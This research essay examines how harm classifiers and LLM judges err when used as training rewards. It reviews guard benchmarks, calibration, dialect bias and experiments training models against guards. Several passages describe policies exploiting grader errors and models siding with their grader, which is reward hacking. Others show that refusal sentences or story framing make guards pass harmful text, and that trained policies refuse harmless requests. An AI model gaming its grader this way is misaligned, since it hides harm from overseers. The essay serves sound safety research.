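The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

This result complicates the finding that rare triggers tend to fade. The phrase "Let me verify" disappeared in an experiment where the policy could discover its value only by writing it and earning a reward. A model that reasons about its grader could deliberately try a trick it would otherwise almost never produce. The o3 experiment measured whose wishes the model followed, not whether it found errors in a grader, so it doesn't show this happening. But it suggests that a trick's rarity before training may be less reassuring for heavily trained models than for the small ones in most of these studies.

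### How far the results conflict

The findings that an imperfect verifier is good enough and that errors can make training collapse are mostly about different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues and Rad and colleagues added random errors, and Egashira and colleagues also found that random errors usually caused only a delay. The collapses came from errors that a policy could trigger at any time. Gupta and Joshi reached the same conclusion from their survey, although 44 of the 46 studies they found that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

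Some disagreement remains about how much random errors harm training. When the checker rejected half of all correct answers, Qwen's score fell by 1.5 points and OLMo's by 13.5 after the same number of steps. Even if the errors only delay learning, the model ends up worse if the developer has to stop before it catches up.

The larger uncertainty is how often real checkers make errors that a policy can exploit. Zhang's test suites apparently made no such errors, at least for small models and short runs, but the 4-billion-parameter judge may well have. I expect harm classifiers to be more like the judge, because they are also learned models that respond to features of the text, and a single feature can affect their verdicts on many prompts.

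### What carries over to harm

The training update depends on the reward values, not on what they measure. So an error that a policy can trigger on many prompts should also be a concern in harm training, even if the classifier's overall error rate is low. Other results are harder to apply to harm classifiers.

About 80% of responses were wrong at the start of the arithmetic experiments, whereas a safety-trained model already gives mostly harmless responses to many prompts. It can also easily earn the full safety reward by refusing. If safety is the only reward, training may favor refusals over a rare trick that fools the classifier, much as it seems to have favored right answers over "let me verify". But the trick will often earn more than a refusal if the reward also counts helpfulness.

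A plateau could also be more dangerous in harm training. The refusal sentences that made guard models pass harmful text mostly appear in harmless responses, so their conditional advantage is probably positive, which in the arithmetic experiments led to a plateau and not a collapse. Suppose the policy learns to open every response with a refusal sentence and the classifier passes all of them. In arithmetic training, learning would stall. With a helpfulness reward, training would continue, and nothing would discourage the policy from following the refusal with the harmful answer that the user wanted. This is an inference from the arithmetic results, but a developer could check for early signs of it by having people label a few hundred of the starting policy's responses and then calculating the conditional advantage of features such as refusal openings, although a positive value should not count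 as reassurance in harm training.

The same loss can also matter more for harm than for code. Reversing a fifth of the groups lowered Plesner and colleagues' code score from 0.890 to 0.884, which few users would notice. Adding the same 0.6 percentage points to a harm rate of 1% would give 60% more harmful responses.

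## How often harm classifiers disagree with people

The usual test of a harm classifier is to run it on responses that people have labelled and report its F1 score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does this for Alibaba's guard models and several competitors, using seven sets of English responses. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Guard model | HarmBench | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | SafeRLHF | Average of all seven |
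|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.2 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 70.5 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 45.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.3 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 49.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 |

At least one other recent guard scores about the same as Qwen3Guard. In *RealGuard* (2026), Roblox Guard 1.0 averages 81.4 across five of these sets and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard averages 81.1. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) scores 92.1, but on users' prompts, which most guards classify better than responses.

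An F1 score doesn't reveal how much harm a guard misses. Feng and colleagues give enough detail to work this out for WildGuardTest, where 282 of 1,688 responses carry a harmful label:

| Guard model | Miss rate (β) | False-alarm rate (α) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 19% | 5% | 0.76 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 24% | 3% | 0.73 |
| WildGuard 7B | 33% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38% | 3% | 0.60 |

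Even Qwen3Guard passes almost one in five harmful responses. If half of a policy's responses to risky prompts were harmful, about one in six of the responses Qwen3Guard rewarded would be harmful.

The same guards can score far better on a different test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of which a majority of three annotators had judged harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed two of the 50 harmful responses (4%) and WildGuard missed one (2%), compared with 38% and 33% on WildGuardTest, a gap much too large to be chance. Eiras and colleagues point out that most of the classifiers they tested came out after JailbreakBench, so their developers may have trained them on the same or similar examples.

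Scores can differ widely even when two papers name the same dataset. *FanarGuard* (2025) reports an F1 of 89 for Llama Guard 3 on SafeRLHF, about twice the figure in the Qwen team's table. On the four other datasets both papers used, Llama Guard 3's scores differ by no more than about two points, so the SafeRLHF gap probably comes from how each team built its test set. *FanarGuard* used all 16,422 prompt-response pairs in the test split.

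### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Some of these errors are disagreements about how strictly to define harm. Qwen3Guard 8B can count "controversial" text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a set of prompts with fairly strict labels, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. WildGuard has no such setting. It scores 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on the OpenAI set, where it flags too much text as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 scores higher on the OpenAI set (79.5) than on Aegis (71.5).

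The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for prompts, the highest in its comparison, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each dataset. Each mode alone averages about 86, slightly below a competitor, PolyGuard, at 87.0. A developer who trains on a mix of prompts can't choose the mode afterwards to suit the labels. The choice of mode matters less for responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6 and the best-mode average is 83.9.

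Guards also differ in which topics they count as harmful. The Qwen team's policy includes deliberate falsehoods about governments and historical events. On the team's own set of 4,038 Chinese responses about politically sensitive topics, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 90.4 and Llama Guard 3 scores 28.0. Llama Guard 3 probably applies a different definition of harm, since it scores almost as well on a Chinese translation of BeaverTails (66.1) as on the English original (67.9). A developer who uses Qwen3Guard as a training signal therefore also trains the model toward the Qwen team's view of political speech.

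Datasets differ in what their labels describe. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that BeaverTails counts a response as safe if it defuses a harmful request, whereas many moderation datasets treat the intent of the request as part of the harm. Human raters also mix up the response and the request. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters judged the whole conversation when they were supposed to judge only the final response. Others marked a response unsafe because it changed the subject without clearly refusing.

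Guard models can make a similar mistake, scoring a response partly on the prompt that came before it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, replaced responses with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. In training, a guard whose scores were based only on the prompt would give all eight responses in a group the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

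Guards with similar flag rates can also disagree about which text to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three guards on answers that models wrote using retrieved documents. The guards flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the answers. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of guards. Two developers using different guards could therefore see similar flag rates but reinforce quite different responses.

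### How much of the error is ambiguity?

No classifier can match every label if people disagree with each other. According to *CourtGuard*, the BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe. Some benchmarks reduce this disagreement by dropping doubtful cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026), for example, leaves out items from one dataset that people gave the middle toxicity score. But a policy in training will also write borderline responses, and the classifier has to give them a reward.

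Automatic judges also make errors on responses that people find clear. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of its authors labelled 240 responses and settled on "ambiguous" or "partial" for 108 of them. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched their labels 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times, so each was wrong on more than a fifth of the clear cases. The researchers deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the error rates would probably be lower in a random sample.

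Other audits found closer agreement. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two LLM judges with three people on 80 examples and found that a judge agreed with a person at least as often as two people agreed with each other. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators labelled 185 responses to harmful requests, and two LLM judges matched the final labels for 178 and 177 of them, or about 96%.

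That second result looks less impressive because only about 15 of the 185 responses were harmful, judging by the published kappa values. The first judge caught 14 of those but also flagged six harmless responses. Used as a penalty in training, it would catch nearly all the harmful responses, but 30% of its penalties would fall on acceptable ones.

### Near-chance accuracy on jailbreak outputs

The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either directly or with one of four jailbreak methods. People rated the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared those ratings with the labels from four classifiers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench.

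The paper's counts are inconsistent. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers through the company Labelbox for another 4,272. The total is 6,642, which matches the abstract, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also describes 1,437 responses as harmful and calls this 78% of the total, when it is 22%. The error is probably in the percentage rather than the count, because the paper reports that higher ratings were rarer.

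The researchers measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 responses. Because half of these were harmful, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The paper gives the average accuracy as both 53% and 57%, which correspond to a J of roughly 0.06 and 0.14.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, which correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16. If the labelled responses were typical, training with this classifier would push Llama towards harm and Gemma away from it. The topic mattered too, and average accuracy rose to 70% when only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge were kept.

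A different threshold would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 50%. A vote among the classifiers wouldn't solve the problem either, because when three of them were wrong, the fourth was usually wrong too.

However, people labelled only responses that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers did this because most jailbreak attempts fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. As a result, the labelled set is much harder to classify than a normal batch of responses. Suppose attacks produce 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless responses, and StrongREJECT flags 900 of each. If a second judge wrongly flags half of those 900 harmless responses and gets the other 8,100 right, its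 false-alarm rate is 50% on the labelled set but only 5% on the full set.

The selection can also hide missed harm. In this example, people never see the 100 harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed. If the second judge catches 90% of the 900 that people labelled but only 20% of those 100, its measured miss rate is 10% and its true miss rate is 17%. This audit is therefore least informative about missed harm, which is the error that matters most here because training rewards it.

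The attacks also made false alarms more likely. One of them, Best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the response that a judge scores as most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 attempts. Training instead favours responses that the classifier scores as harmless, so it would tend to find harms that the classifier misses.

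### Words and styles that change the verdict

Pandit and colleagues found a clear case of the Safe RLHF cost model reacting to keywords. One response told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and suggested calling a locksmith. The model rated this response unsafe. It also rated a refusal unsafe, apparently because the refusal described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

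The effect was large in their test of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy. That policy's own cost model passed only 94 responses, of which human experts judged 86 safe. Pandit and colleagues' new cost model passed 786, of which the experts judged 714 safe. The old model must therefore have flagged at least 88% of the safe responses. Yet about the same share of passed responses was harmful for both models (8.5% for the old and 9.2% for the new), so an audit of only the passed responses would have rated them almost equal.

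This is hard to reconcile with the original Safe RLHF tests, in which the cost model put 85% to 96% of responses on the correct side of zero. The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Pandit and colleagues drew theirs from their own collection, which includes jailbreaks and harmless questions with alarming words, and they trained their cost model on examples from the same project. But the Safe RLHF cost model also did badly on XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts designed to test for this kind of error. Human reviewers judged that the Safe RLHF policy had handled 400 of the prompts correctly, while the cost model scored 32 as correct.

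Pandit and colleagues blame the training method as well as the keywords. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises its score. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero.

Refusal wording causes the opposite error. WildGuard already missed 33% of harmful responses in WildGuardTest. When Feng and colleagues added "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of the responses, WildGuard passed another 38% that it had previously flagged, so it missed about 70% in total. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed fewer than 1% of verdicts, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Qwen3Guard 8B was much more robust, and three different refusal sentences together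 led it to pass only 6% of harmful responses.

Small guards were usually easier to fool than large ones from the same family. This matters because a developer may choose a small guard for training, where it has to score millions of responses. On a second test set, a refusal at the end of a harmful response flipped 39% of Llama Guard 3 1B's verdicts, compared with 8% for a refusal at the start.

Qwen3Guard labels refusals as well as harm, and the Qwen team's mixed reward caps the score of anything labelled a refusal. One might hope that this would catch a harmful answer with an apology attached. But when a refusal sentence made Qwen3Guard 8B pass a harmful response, it changed the refusal label in only 19% of cases. Most of the other responses would presumably get the full helpfulness reward. (The team trained with the 4B version, which Feng and colleagues did not test.)

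Eiras and colleagues looked at style. They had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news reports or stories, and a person relabelled the results. The new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed what was harmful. Bullet points made little difference to the classifiers' verdicts, but stories made a lot:

| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, stories | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, stories |
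|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five extra misses. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase amounts to 12, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The first three classifiers became more likely to pass a response of either kind when it was a story. A policy trained against one of them would therefore have a reason to write stories. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories, so it would give a policy no such reason. Eiras and colleagues did not train a policy. (They also tried to deceive the judges deliberately, with much larger effects.)

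### Rewording the definition of harm

The wording of the safety policy in an LLM judge's prompt can also affect the judge's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on up to 500 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite they reviewed kept the policy's meaning.

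Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt changes. The researchers measured this by running the original prompt three times, and found that between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed. They then subtracted this from the effect of rewording:

| Judge | Extra verdicts changed by rewording | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
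| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 59.0% |

For three of the judges, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of any rewording, with a maximum of 9.1% for DeepSeek. The abstract lists 9.1% as the maximum for any rewording, but changing the sentence structure had an effect of 10.4% on Gemini.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe, as it should have been. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The sample contained far more ambiguous cases than the dataset it came from, which probably made the lenient policy's effect larger than it would be on ordinary cases.

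They also report that 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts came from meaning-preserving rewrites of cases where the human labels were clear. These shares include random variation. For GPT-5.6-sol the share was 31%, although rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

A developer normally finalizes the judge's prompt before training, so any errors caused by its wording are probably systematic, while variation between identical runs is closer to random error. The choice of threshold matters most, because a lenient policy would change a third or more of the verdicts in this sample from a penalty to a reward.

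### Confidence scores

Some training methods use a classifier's score directly, without turning it into a verdict. If the score is meant to be a probability of harm, it should be calibrated, so that about 90% of responses that score 0.9 are harmful. Otherwise, a limit on the average score doesn't correspond to a limit on the share of harmful responses.

Liu, Huang and colleagues checked the calibration of nine guards. They grouped verdicts by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On four sets of responses, the average gap ranged from 11.4 percentage points for MD-Judge to 28.0 for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Llama Guard 3 had a gap of 24.0 points. Most verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had 90% to 100% confidence, including many that were wrong.

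Developers who send only a guard's low-confidence judgments to human reviewers will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides the guard's raw scores by a constant so that its probabilities become less extreme. With a constant chosen on a different dataset, it reduced Llama Guard 3's gap only from 24.0 to 22.0 points. At the usual 50% threshold, it also can't make the guard flag a harm it missed, because it never changes which label is more probable.

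### Measuring errors on the policy's own responses

Liu, Huang and colleagues also split a set of jailbreak responses by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60.0 on responses from Llama 2 and 91.2 on those from Starling, another chat model. The F1 score of one version of Aegis-Guard ranged from 31.2 to 89.3. The researchers suggest that guards trained on one model's responses do worse on responses from other models.

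Part of the difference may arise because F1 falls when harm is rare, even if the guard is equally good at recognising it. A guard with α = 5% and β = 20% has an F1 of 86% if half the responses are harmful and 58% if only 5% are. This may partly explain why eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2, which refuses a lot. A guard's F1 would also drop as training made a policy safer, so a developer needs to know α and β separately.

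Even the direction of the errors can change from one set of responses to another, so error rates borrowed from another study may mislead. The two judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* mostly raised false alarms. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors labelled 200 responses to check GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for their results. It agreed with them 93% of the time, but 13 of its 14 errors were missed harms, giving a miss rate of 12% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

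A developer can measure both rates before training by having people label a sample of the starting policy's responses to the training prompts. The sample has to include responses that the classifier passed. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label 200 of the flagged responses and 800 of the rest. They find 160 harmful responses among the flagged ones and 16 among the others. Across all 10,000 responses, the classifier therefore caught an estimated 800 harmful responses and missed 180, so it misses about 18% of harmful responses (β) and flags about 2% of harmless ones (α). Because the estimate of missed harm depends on just 16 responses, the true β could be from about 12% to 27%.

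The developer can use the same labels to check whether the misses have something in common. If most of the 16 are stories or open with an apology, labelling more passed responses in those styles would be more useful than enlarging the whole sample. The developer would also need to label new responses during training, because a style that makes up 1% of the starting policy's responses adds only about eight to a sample of 800 but may be much more common a few hundred updates later.

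## What happened when models were trained against harm classifiers

Some early evidence on how a classifier's scores change a model dates from 2021. At the time, most language models only continued text, and researchers worried mainly about toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language that would drive people out of a discussion.

### Detoxification and dialect

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used classifiers in three ways to reduce the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, none of which involved reinforcement learning. They removed web pages that the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built for online comments, scored above a threshold, and trained the model on the rest. They had the model write up to four continuations and kept the first one that a second classifier scored as non-toxic. They also used a third classifier to steer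 the model's internal activations as it wrote.

The three methods together worked very well by Perspective's scores. Given a toxic prompt and 25 attempts, the original model wrote at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, compared with 8% for the treated model. Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. The raters agreed that treatment reduced toxicity, but after the strongest treatments they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Under the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Treatment had removed much of the toxic text, so most of what still scored highly was false alarms. Lowering the score further might have required removing harmless text about gay people.

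Filtering the training data had already made the model worse at predicting text. The strictest threshold kept only 22% of the web pages. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered data did worse on sentences about female actors. Filtering also worsened prediction more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

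These measurements can understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the average loss per token (the usual measure of prediction error) on an n-token text rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. A filter could therefore make 100-token passages about women a hundred times rarer while raising the loss on them by less than 0.05 per token.

Perspective's scores were also misleading about the treated model's behaviour. When prompted with tweets in African-American English, the model wrote something Perspective scored as toxic 22% of the time, compared with 14% for tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference in a sample of 100 continuations per dialect.

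Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2. They used pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in White-aligned English, so a difference in topic could not explain the results. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high.

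Crowdworkers also compared continuations from treated models with GPT-2's own. The treated models' continuations were less toxic, but they were usually less fluent and strayed further from the topic. Quality was consistently worse for prompts in African-American English. Some of the quality loss probably arose because the classifiers were trained on news-site comments and the test used tweets, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap between dialects widened as treatment got stronger.

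Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A classifier trained on such labels systematically flags harmless text that uses the dialect or mentions minorities. A model optimised against that classifier becomes worse at this kind of language, which a falling toxicity score would not show.

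### Qwen3Guard as the reward

The reinforcement learning experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is a more direct test, because it trained the same model with two rewards built on the same guard. The guard-only reward r is 1 if both the reasoning and the answer pass, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward also uses w, a helpfulness score from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

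- r = min(−10, w) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, w) if the answer is a refusal
- r = w otherwise

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on 6,700 harmful requests in its ordinary mode and 13,700 in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers. The team then tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. WildGuard and the large general model Qwen3-235B judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding general requests.

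| Mode | Model | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary | Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary | Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking | Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
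| Thinking | Mixed reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

Most of the guard-only model's refusals were probably appropriate, because about 90% of the test prompts were harmful. But if its 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, it must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts (64%), since refusing only the harmful ones would give a rate of 90.5%. Yet its win rate on Arena-Hard fell by only a point, and its math and coding scores hardly changed. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that resembled its training prompts, while still answering ordinary requests.

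The mixed-reward model refused only 5.3% of prompts, so it must have responded to most harmful requests in some other way, such as with a warning or a harmless version of what the user wanted. Its capability results were more mixed. In thinking mode, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, a larger drop than the guard-only model's.

### Why the two judges disagree

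In ordinary mode, one judge rated 98.1% of the mixed-reward model's responses safe and the other rated 86.5% safe. The shares rated unsafe, 1.9% and 13.5%, differ by a factor of seven.

WildGuard was already more lenient than Qwen3-235B before training, when it labeled 35.3% of responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B labeled 52.5% unsafe. At that point, WildGuard passed at least a third of the responses Qwen3-235B flagged. After training with the mixed reward, WildGuard passed at least 86% of the responses Qwen3-235B flagged.

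One possible reason is that the policy learned to write harmful responses that guard models miss. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may share blind spots, such as the weakness for refusal sentences that Feng and colleagues found. Training may instead have removed the most obvious harm first, leaving borderline responses on which a strict judge and a lenient one disagree. Qwen3-235B may also have wrongly flagged about one in eight harmless redirections. Its 99.7% figure for the guard-only model doesn't rule this out, because that model wrote almost nothing but refusals, which are easy to judge.

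The reward may have allowed borderline text. The guard-only formula rejects anything that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", but the mixed formula penalises "unsafe" text, and the report doesn't specify whether that includes controversial text.

The lower figure isn't necessarily a safe lower limit. An earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so the judge and the reward may make some of the same mistakes. By both judges' ratings, training made the model much safer. The unsafe share fell by about three quarters according to one and by 95% according to the other. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, people would have to label the responses the judges rated differently. If the rates cover the whole test set, there are at least 256 of these, which is a manageable number.

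### Three causes of over-refusal

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

The first problem is false alarms. If a classifier often flags good answers to medical questions as harmful, the model gets more reward for refusing those questions than for answering them. A more accurate classifier would fix this.

A reward that doesn't measure helpfulness can cause over-refusal even when the classifier is perfect, because a refusal and a good answer get the same reward. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with a reward model trained on human rankings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that the first policy trained against it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. The annotators had ranked too few refusals of harmless prompts as bad, so the reward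 model scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the worst of the problem by adding low-ranked refusals for all the harmless prompts.

A policy may also refuse because refusal is the safest way to pass the classifier. Suppose the classifier is accurate and helpfulness earns a reward, but the policy often includes dangerous detail when it tries to answer chemistry questions. Refusing avoids that risk. The policy needs to get better at writing safe answers, and a better classifier won't help it improve if it almost never writes a safe answer.

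Let p be the chance that the classifier flags an attempt to answer. By the formula for the flag rate, p = α + J·h, where h is now the chance that the attempt is harmful. False alarms raise p through α, and a clumsy policy raises it through h. The reward determines how large p can get before refusing pays better. In this table the helpfulness values are invented, with w = 3 for an answer under Qwen's mixed reward, and helpfulness scores of 0.9 for an answer and 0.5 for a polite refusal under OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety:

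| Reward | Refusal earns | Passed answer earns | Flagged answer earns | Refusing pays better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, guard-only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen, mixed | −5 | 3 | −10 | 62% |
| OpenAI, helpfulness × safety | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 44% |

Under the guard-only reward, a refusal has a higher expected reward than any answer that might be flagged. The other two rewards can favor answers that risk a flag, including harmful ones. If the classifier misses more than 38% of some kind of harmful answer, Qwen's mixed reward favors that kind of answer over a refusal. For the product reward, the threshold is 56%. A safe redirection would score higher than a refusal under either reward, but training can reinforce it only if the policy produces one.

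Developers can avoid this by penalising only refusals of harmless prompts. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) mixes known harmless prompts into training and subtracts a penalty when the model refuses one. When the safety reward and the refusal penalty had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers, so the final version gives safety a much larger weight. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard and gives a reward of up to 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On prompts that are merely sensitive, it gives only 0.5 for safety and another 1.0 for complying. Both methods depend on the prompts being sorted correctly.

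LLM judges can also overvalue refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example in which a judge ranked four responses to a harmless request and put the refusal second, ahead of two answers that didn't use the files available to the model. Training on that ranking would reinforce the refusal, although the judge had been instructed to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases.

The summary figures that developers publish usually don't show which cause is responsible. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, reports that the model on average refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. It therefore fails to comply with nearly a fifth of harmless requests. Explaining that figure would require knowing how often the training judge flagged good answers, and how it scored a refusal and a helpful answer to the same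 harmless prompt.

### Splitting the judgement into small questions

Mu and colleagues replaced the overall verdict on a response with a set of yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "criticises the user". A grading model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

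total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Refusing a request earns a bonus when the policy calls for a refusal and a penalty when it calls for an answer. The researchers wrote rules for ranking responses, generated examples of good and bad ones, and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the examples as the rules did. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grading prompts.

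On those labelled responses, average accuracy per proposition rose with grader size, from 44% for the smallest grader to 68%, 75% and then 94% for the largest. A reward that combines several propositions will be wrong more often than the grader's judgment of any single one. If errors were independent, a grader with 94% accuracy would judge every proposition in a set of five correctly about 73% of the time.

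The researchers also trained policies with graders of each size. The policies were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. A developer who tracked only harmful output would have seen little difference between the graders.

With the largest grader, human evaluators compared three policies:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
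|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings (corrected) | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, and rule-based rewards score higher, 97.1 to 91.7. The F1 score weights harm and over-refusal equally, which many developers would not do. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 4.1% of responses from the rule-based policy and 1.0% from the policy trained on human rankings. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they didn't know which model had written each response.

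### Scaling the penalty with severity

Rule-based rewards still depend on deciding which requests to refuse. The safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5 is instead based on how much harm the response would enable. OpenAI accordingly rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to prohibit responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the policy allows a general overview of how car thieves work, but not step-by-step instructions.

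Because the safety score is graded, a mild violation still receives part of the reward. Suppose a slightly too detailed answer scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while a polite refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness receives 0.5. A reward that gave zero for any violation would favour the refusal. Graded scoring should therefore produce fewer severe violations but perhaps more mild ones.

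Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to give safe completions and one to refuse harmful requests, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Its failures tended to be less severe.

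The difference was larger between OpenAI's released models. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, which was trained to refuse, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

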